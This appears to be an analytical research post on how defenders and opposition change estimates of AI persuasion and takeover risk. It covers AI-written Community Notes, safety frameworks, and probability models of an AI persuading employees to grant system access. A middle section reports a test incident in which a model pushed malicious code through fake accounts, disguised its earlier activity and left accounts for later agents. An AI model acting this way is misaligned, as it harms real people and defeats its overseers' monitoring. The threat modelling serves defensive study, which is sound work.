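Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at X's parent company, SpaceXAI. Since September 2025, outside developers and the company have been able to run AI programs that propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which appear. The number of helpful notes that X displays each day has since risen by 86%.

One program, the company's own Community Writer, accounts for much of this. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. It submitted the first note on 60% of posts where it competed with other writers. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

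This is good evidence that defenders can use AI to answer more claims, but it doesn't show that people see the answers much sooner. A note needs about ten ratings before X will display it, and 54% of notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer. *Better with Experience* makes the same point about health notes, that writing them faster doesn't speed up rating. The Community Writer reduces the burden on raters by deleting its own unpromising notes, and it produces more than half of the displayed notes with only 22% of all ratings.

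An earlier field test had less encouraging results. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of an AI writer's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes, and the successful human notes reached it faster, after a median of 5.9 hours. The AI's disadvantage came partly from submitting later, which left its notes with fewer ratings. It still had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system X introduced in February 2026, in which X's AI model drafts a note and volunteers suggest improvements.

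X could display AI notes without waiting for human ratings, but whoever controlled the AI would then control the corrections. Relying on one writer for half of the displayed notes already carries a smaller version of this risk. If the Community Writer were misaligned, volunteers could reject its false notes, but they could not rate notes it did not write. They could write those notes themselves, as they still do for many posts, but more slowly and only if they noticed the omission.

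Raters are another weak point. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites work showing that even a small fraction of low-quality raters can keep helpful notes from appearing. An attacker with enough accounts could use this to delay a correction without having to rebut it.

### An operation from launch to exposure

Somebody has to discover a hidden operation before defenders can answer it. An incident from July 2026 shows how long each stage can take. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In the most severe case, AISI (2026) reports, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, to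 accept the code.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The unsanctioned activity begins |
| 28 July | AISI's security team notices unusual data transfers and stops every run within an hour |
| 4 August | AISI tells the public, having first notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the project |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses of why the model did it |

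The intended audience was only the project's maintainers and a few other people the model contacted directly. A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it on an isolated system built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI discovered the operation within about three days, but it had the unusual advantages of running the model on its own computers and specialising in security. Even so, AISI's *Incident Report* explains that general monitoring caught the data transfers after the fact, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. The alert was about the transfers, not the deception, so a model that sent misleading messages through an ordinary office account might never have triggered it.

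Stopping one copy of the model might not have ended the operation either. An agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

The case is weak evidence about how often models would behave this way in normal use. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards against cyber misuse. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations. The instructions for some runs also wrongly told the model that the intended solution was off limits. The model was trying to finish a difficult task, and nothing in AISI's account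 suggests that it wanted lasting power.

The model also often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replays that the model gave invalid justifications for this belief. It frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. This could slow a defence, because someone monitoring a model's reasoning could read such a justification and conclude that no real person was in danger.

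### When nobody else hears the claim

No rival persuader argued with the fake accounts. The project was safe because the person who had to approve the code was suspicious. It also helped that the request was public, which let an outsider examine it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

When a minister talks privately with an AI assistant, no outsider hears the conversation. A defender's answer, however persuasive, cannot reach the minister until someone reads the logs or the minister repeats the assistant's claim to a colleague who knows better.

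Waiting before acting on the claim increases the chance that this happens, but only if others can find out. The table uses invented numbers to compare two offices. In the first, the assistant's advice goes to a second team, which has a 20% chance each day of noticing a lie. In the second, only the minister sees the advice, and the daily chance is 2%.

| Days before the decision | Chance that the lie goes unnoticed, advice shared | Chance that the lie goes unnoticed, advice private |
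|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | 51% | 94% |
| 7 | 21% | 87% |
| 14 | 4% | 75% |

A week's delay protects the first office fairly well but does little for the second. It could even help the attacker there by giving the assistant another week to strengthen its case. An office that delays should therefore have someone outside the conversation see the AI's main factual claims during that time. Delay is also a drawback in itself, so it makes sense to reserve it for decisions where a mistake would be hard to repair.

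### Decisions that people can and cannot undo

The value of a late correction depends on what people did before it came. If an AI gives an official false information on Monday and the official acts on it that afternoon, a colleague who exposes the lie on Wednesday is too late to prevent that action.

| What the official did on Monday | What people can still do on Wednesday |
|---|---|
| Postponed an audit by a month | Put it back on the calendar, two days late |
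| Gave the AI access to more computers | Withdraw the access, but not undo everything the AI did with it |
| Let the public download a powerful model | Stop further downloads, but not retrieve the copies people already have |

The audit is the easiest case for defenders. A correction can restore the original plan, and even without one, the AI's effect on the official's opinion will probably fade over the following months. The official may also reconsider when the audit next comes up. But the downloaded copies cannot be recalled, even if the official later has doubts.

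Access to computers is the most awkward case because it is harder to reverse than it looks. An administrator can withdraw a permission in seconds, but the AI may already have used it to copy itself elsewhere or create other ways in. AISI stopped its test runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. To judge whether a permission is reversible, an organisation should estimate how long the AI would have access before someone noticed a problem, and what it could do in that time.

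The timing of a decision also affects which experimental results are relevant. Chen and colleagues found an effect of 13 points straight after the conversation and about five points a month later. The five-point effect is a better guide to a decision that people will revisit, but the 13-point effect is more relevant to an irreversible decision made the same day, because neither a later correction nor the fading of the effect would undo that decision.

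Elections combine features of both. Voters have months to hear the other side, but they can't change their votes after election day. If a false post appeared at 8 p.m. the day before the vote, and writing and rating a note took the median times in *Beyond the Crowd*, the note would appear at about 1:30 p.m. on election day, after many people had voted. With the shorter times in *Better with Experience*, it would appear between 8:30 and 10:30 a.m. That is a useful improvement, but most posts with a proposed note in the study by Slaughter and colleagues never displayed one.

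Organisations have more freedom than electorates because they can often divide an irreversible decision into smaller steps. A company could give an AI access to one isolated system for a fortnight, have another team inspect what it did, and then extend the access. Each step leaves time for a correction to arrive. Any such procedure is weakest in its exception for emergencies, because an attacker can easily invent an emergency. A company could limit the exception by letting one person act alone only on urgent steps that others can reverse, such as pausing a system. For irreversible steps, a second person would still have to check the claim independently of the AI first.

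## How opposition enters an estimate of takeover risk

Any estimate of takeover risk includes an assumption about opponents, stated or not. If analysts expect an AI to be as influential in the world as it was in a test where nobody argued against it, they are assuming that nobody will counter it in time. Estimating the probability that AIs end up in control also requires a judgement about everything people and other AIs might do to stop them.

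### Opponents in arguments about takeover

Carlsmith breaks the argument for catastrophe into six premises, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the probabilities. In 2021 this gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later.

Persuasion matters to the first and fifth of Carlsmith's premises. The first is that people will be able to build AI systems with advanced capabilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the premises in a table that includes persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that bring significant power, along with scientific research and political strategy. The fifth is that power-seeking by misaligned AIs will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity. Carlsmith originally gave this a 40% chance if the first four premises hold.

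Experiments with a single chatbot show how well an AI can persuade, so they provide evidence for Carlsmith's first premise. Opposition belongs in the fifth premise, to which he assigns a probability of 40%. If better defenders lowered that to 20%, his original estimate would also halve, from about 5% to about 2.5%. But the 40% is already a judgement about how the whole struggle turns out, including people's resistance. Lowering it because rival campaigns and journalists exist may count the same opponents twice. A reduction makes sense only if one expects stronger opposition than Carlsmith did.

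The fifth premise also concerns the *combined* effect of power-seeking, and Carlsmith puts less weight than some writers on one actor dominating the world. Several misaligned AIs could therefore disempower people without sharing a plan. Two of them might cancel each other's influence over an election while both gain control of computers and money. Rivalry between persuaders protects people only if at least one of the rivals wants humans to stay in control, or needs them to.

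Holden Karnofsky's essay "AI could defeat all of us combined" (2022) makes a much stronger assumption. Karnofsky asks what would happen if AIs with roughly human skills, and about as numerous as humans, worked together to overthrow humanity. In this scenario, they could bribe, fool, blackmail or convince people to help them. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate and doesn't argue that they will, so they face human opponents but no opposition from aligned AI.

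The essay's conclusion therefore applies only if the AIs cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that united AIs would win 60% of the time and divided ones 5% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that they unite, the risk of takeover is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 22%. Anyone who quoted 60% as the risk would be assuming that no AIs will defend against a takeover.

In the tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, participants have to decide how persuasive the AIs are. A single answer can easily confuse an AI's gross effect with its net effect after opposition. Two players might agree that an AI could persuade almost anyone in private, yet disagree about its influence on a government because only one of them imagines a rival AI advising the same officials. The exercise would be clearer if players first decided how persuasive the AI was alone and then who could counter it.

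The *AI 2027* scenario includes opponents. A whistleblower tells the press that the leading company's AI is misaligned, and the government tightens its oversight. In the darker of the two endings, the right people hear the warning but don't act on it, and the company keeps using the AI. The AI later makes a secret deal with a rival Chinese AI, which was best able to expose the plot.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives opposition much more space in its chapter on cyberattacks than in its chapter on influence and manipulation. In the manipulation chapter, Bengio and colleagues mention competing viewpoints in one clause, among several reasons why manipulation may be harder outside the laboratory. In the cyberattack chapter, they discuss the offence-defence balance separately, describing how defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, and how decisions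 about access, research funding and standards could favour either side. They add that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality, while attackers face no such constraint. A court or health agency that wanted to use AI against manipulation would probably have the same difficulty.

### What company safety frameworks count

Many AI companies have a safety framework, a document that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks treat manipulation very differently.

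Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if Google took no precautions. Version 3.1 came out in April and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls this level exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

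Google considers opposition to manipulation when it recommends how carefully to protect a model from theft. It recommends the same level of security for weapons and manipulation risks, which should stop malicious insiders and well-resourced criminals but perhaps not a government. Google reasons that the theft of a model that could help build weapons would be highly damaging, partly because some of those weapons are hard to defend against. It argues that harm from manipulation would come more slowly, and cites "the viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse" as a reason against costlier security.

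This argument is reasonable for mass campaigns but much weaker for private conversations with officials. Google also doesn't estimate how much manipulation these social defences would prevent, so an outsider cannot check whether the security level is right.

The framework classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning one that comes from people using the model to do harm. So when a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before it releases the model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it. A misaligned AI might try to persuade those staff first, since they train it, test it and decide what it can access.

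A separate threshold covers part of this gap. A model reaches it when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically reviews the risk from misalignment, including the risk from high-stakes use inside the company, and can add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

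Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a manipulation study with 610 participants. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the subject. Google measured whether participants changed their opinions and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro was significantly more effective than the flashcards, but not significantly more effective than the previous model. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, with no sign of greater success. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

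The petitions and donations make this study more informative than one that records only opinions. But nobody argued against the chatbot, so the result is another gross effect. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a later design with two kinds of AI steering, again with a group that receives no AI persuasion as the baseline.

Google tested stealth separately, mostly on tasks that don't involve persuading anyone. In one, the model plays a customer support agent that can finish more work by breaking rules while avoiding occasional automatic checks. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 that tested awareness of its situation. An AI that manipulated an official while hiding the manipulation from colleagues would need both persuasion and stealth. A model could look safe on both tests and still be dangerous if each ability made the other more effective.

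Other assessments similarly separate manipulation from loss of control. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers harmful manipulation under misuse and loss of control in a separate chapter. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation, along with weapons and cybersecurity, as a dual-use capability and covers loss of control elsewhere.

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. This version concentrates on three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capability. OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

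The last two are defences against customers, and a misaligned model might not follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's framework also lists "undermining safeguards" as an area for research, which is closer to this problem because it could include talking a human overseer out of a precaution.

A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi accepts that society has to provide much of the response but thinks OpenAI should still track the risk. This criticism is fair, because journalists and regulators could prepare better if the company told them how persuasive its models were becoming.

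The first version of OpenAI's framework went to the opposite extreme. According to Zvi, it rated persuasion "critical" only if a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their own interests. An attacker that can choose among many targets needs far less persuasive ability than that.

### An illustration for mass opinion

Suppose 51.3% of voters support a ballot measure that would require independent audits of powerful AI systems (the numbers in this example are invented). A misaligned AI campaigns against the measure, reaching 20% of voters and lowering support among them by ten percentage points. If nobody counters the campaign, support across the electorate falls by 0.2 × 10, or two points, to 49.3%, and the measure fails.

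Defenders reduce the loss by their own reach multiplied by their own effect. The table shows how many points of support the measure loses.

| Defenders' reach | Defenders half as persuasive as the attacker | Equally persuasive | Half as persuasive again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% of voters, half the attacker's reach | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% of voters, the same as the attacker's | 1.0 | 0 | gains 1.0 |

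The measure fails if it loses more than 1.3 points. That happens whenever there are no defenders, and also when defenders have half the attacker's reach and half its persuasiveness. It passes in every other case. Defenders who are as persuasive as the attacker but have half its reach remove only half of the attacker's influence, but that is enough for the measure to pass.

The result depends on the starting margin. If support had started at 50.5%, the same defenders would have lost, and if it had started at 60%, their side would have won without them. Turning a net shift in opinion into a risk therefore requires estimating how close the relevant decisions are likely to be, given that an attacker who could choose among elections would target the close ones.

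The same gap in reach also matters more as both sides become more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points with every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. If this trend continues and both sides start with an effect of ten points, models trained with a hundred times the computing power would raise each side's effect to 13.6 points. Defenders with half the attacker's reach would then leave a loss of about 1.4 points instead of 1.0, and the measure would fail.

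### An illustration for key people

Now suppose the AI wants access to a secure system, and any one of 20 employees can grant it. Let *p* be the chance of persuading each employee when nobody interferes, and *c* the share of those successes that opposition prevents. The chance of persuading a particular employee is then *p*(1 − *c*). If the employees' decisions are independent, the chance of persuading at least one of *k* employees is

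1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ᵏ.

If *p* = 10% and *c* = 50%, each employee now has a 5% chance of giving in and a 95% chance of holding out. The chance that all 20 hold out is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the AI has a 64% chance of getting access. The table also shows the case where only five people can grant access.

| Share of successes that opposition prevents | 20 people can grant access | 5 people can grant access |
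|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 41% |
| 50% | 64% | 23% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% |

On the ballot measure, removing half of the AI's influence halved its effect, which was enough to keep it from changing the result. Every vote counts equally, so voters who resist the AI offset those who don't. Here, the AI needs only one of 20 employees to say yes, so removing half of its influence lowers the risk only from 88% to 64%. To reduce the risk to 5%, opposition would have to prevent about 97% of the successes the AI would otherwise have with individual employees.

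The value of *c* may also be much lower for private conversations than for mass campaigns, even with the same opponents. Rival parties and reporters might remove 90% of an AI's influence on voters but prevent only 10% of its successes with employees, because they never hear those conversations. The AI would then still have an 85% chance of getting access. Applying the 90% figure from election research to employees would put that chance at 18%.

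The 10% chance of persuading each person is an assumption, since experiments usually report average shifts in opinion rather than how many people would take a particular action. As a rough comparison, 7% of people in the first study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues moved at least 40 points when an AI argued for a conspiracy theory. If 7% were the right figure for employees, the unopposed AI would have a 77% chance of persuading at least one of 20. But the people in the study were already unsure and had nothing at stake. If the true figure were 1%, the risk would be 18% even without opposition.

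The risk also grows over time. If an AI had an 18% chance of success in one year and could approach the same 20 people with a new request every year, it would have a 63% chance over five years. Opposition would have to remain just as effective throughout, including in years when nothing had gone wrong and the precautions seemed unnecessary.

### What the share prevented depends on

*c* is hard to guess directly but easier to estimate in steps. Opponents prevent a success only if someone outside the conversation learns of the AI's claim, answers before the employee acts, and changes the employee's mind. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 60% and 80%, each given that the earlier steps have happened, then *c* is their product, 24%, and the AI has a 79% chance of persuading at least one of the 20 employees.

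| Improvement | Share of successes prevented | Chance that the AI gets access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 79% |
| Every rebuttal changes the employee's mind | 30% | 77% |
| Someone outside learns of every claim | 48% | 66% |

Perfect rebuttals achieve very little in this example because opponents seldom get to use them. It would help more if someone outside the conversation saw every claim. Real organisations will have different weak points, but a defender can use the same calculation to find which step most needs attention. For a public rumour, outsiders hear the claim by definition, so the speed and quality of the answer matter more.

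The formula also assumes that a failed approach has no consequences for the AI, but a suspicious employee might report it. Suppose opposition has reduced the AI's chance of persuading each employee to 5%, and the AI approaches them one at a time. If each approach also has a 10% chance of failing in a way that exposes the AI, and exposure ends the whole attempt, the AI's overall chance of success falls from 64% to 32%. A defender can therefore halve the risk without making any employee harder to persuade, provided the organisation acts on the first credible report and stops every copy of the AI that could continue the attempt.

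### When successes are linked or several people must agree

The 20 employees may not decide independently. If they all rely on the same AI for summaries, or have all read the same forged document, a lie that fools one may fool the rest. In the extreme case, they all give in or all refuse. The table compares this case with independent decisions when each employee has a 5% chance of giving in.

| Whom the AI has to persuade | Independent decisions | Everyone decides alike |
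|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 people | 64% | 5% |
| Any three of 20 people | 8% | 5% |
| Both of two particular people | 0.25% | 5% |

When the AI needs to persuade only one person, links between people's decisions lower the risk. Twenty people who think alike give it only one real chance instead of 20, so an estimate that wrongly assumes they decide independently will be too high.

The opposite is true when two particular people must both approve a request. If they judge it independently, the AI's chance is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. If they always agree, the second person adds no protection and the chance is one in 20. They could end up agreeing this way if both read the same AI's assessment before signing.

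Most real cases lie between these extremes. One success can also make the next more likely. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of persuading each of two officials, but the first, once persuaded, vouches for it and raises its chance with the second to 50%. Its chance of persuading both is then 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% it would be if the officials had never spoken. This is another reason for officials to decide before they confer.

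Requiring more approvals still helps a lot if the people who give them are reasonably independent. With 20 possible targets and no opposition, needing to persuade three people instead of one lowers the AI's chance of success from 88% to 32%. If opposition also halves its chance of persuading each person, its chance of success falls to 8%. Neither measure is nearly as effective alone, which is a good reason to include an organisation's rules in a risk estimate along with the persuasiveness of its defenders.

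### From access to takeover

Persuading an employee is only one step towards a takeover. The AI would still have to use its new access to gain lasting control, and people might detect it and withdraw the access first. If getting access led to a takeover one time in ten, the 64% chance of getting it would mean a 6.4% risk of takeover from this kind of persuasion.

Persuasion is only one way to get access. Suppose the AI has an independent 20% chance of breaking into the system without anyone's help. With a 64% chance of persuading an employee, its overall chance of getting in is 71%. If opposition cuts the chance of persuasion to 18%, the overall chance falls to 34%. Even if opposition cut the chance of persuasion to zero, the AI would still have its 20% chance of breaking in, and more reason to try.
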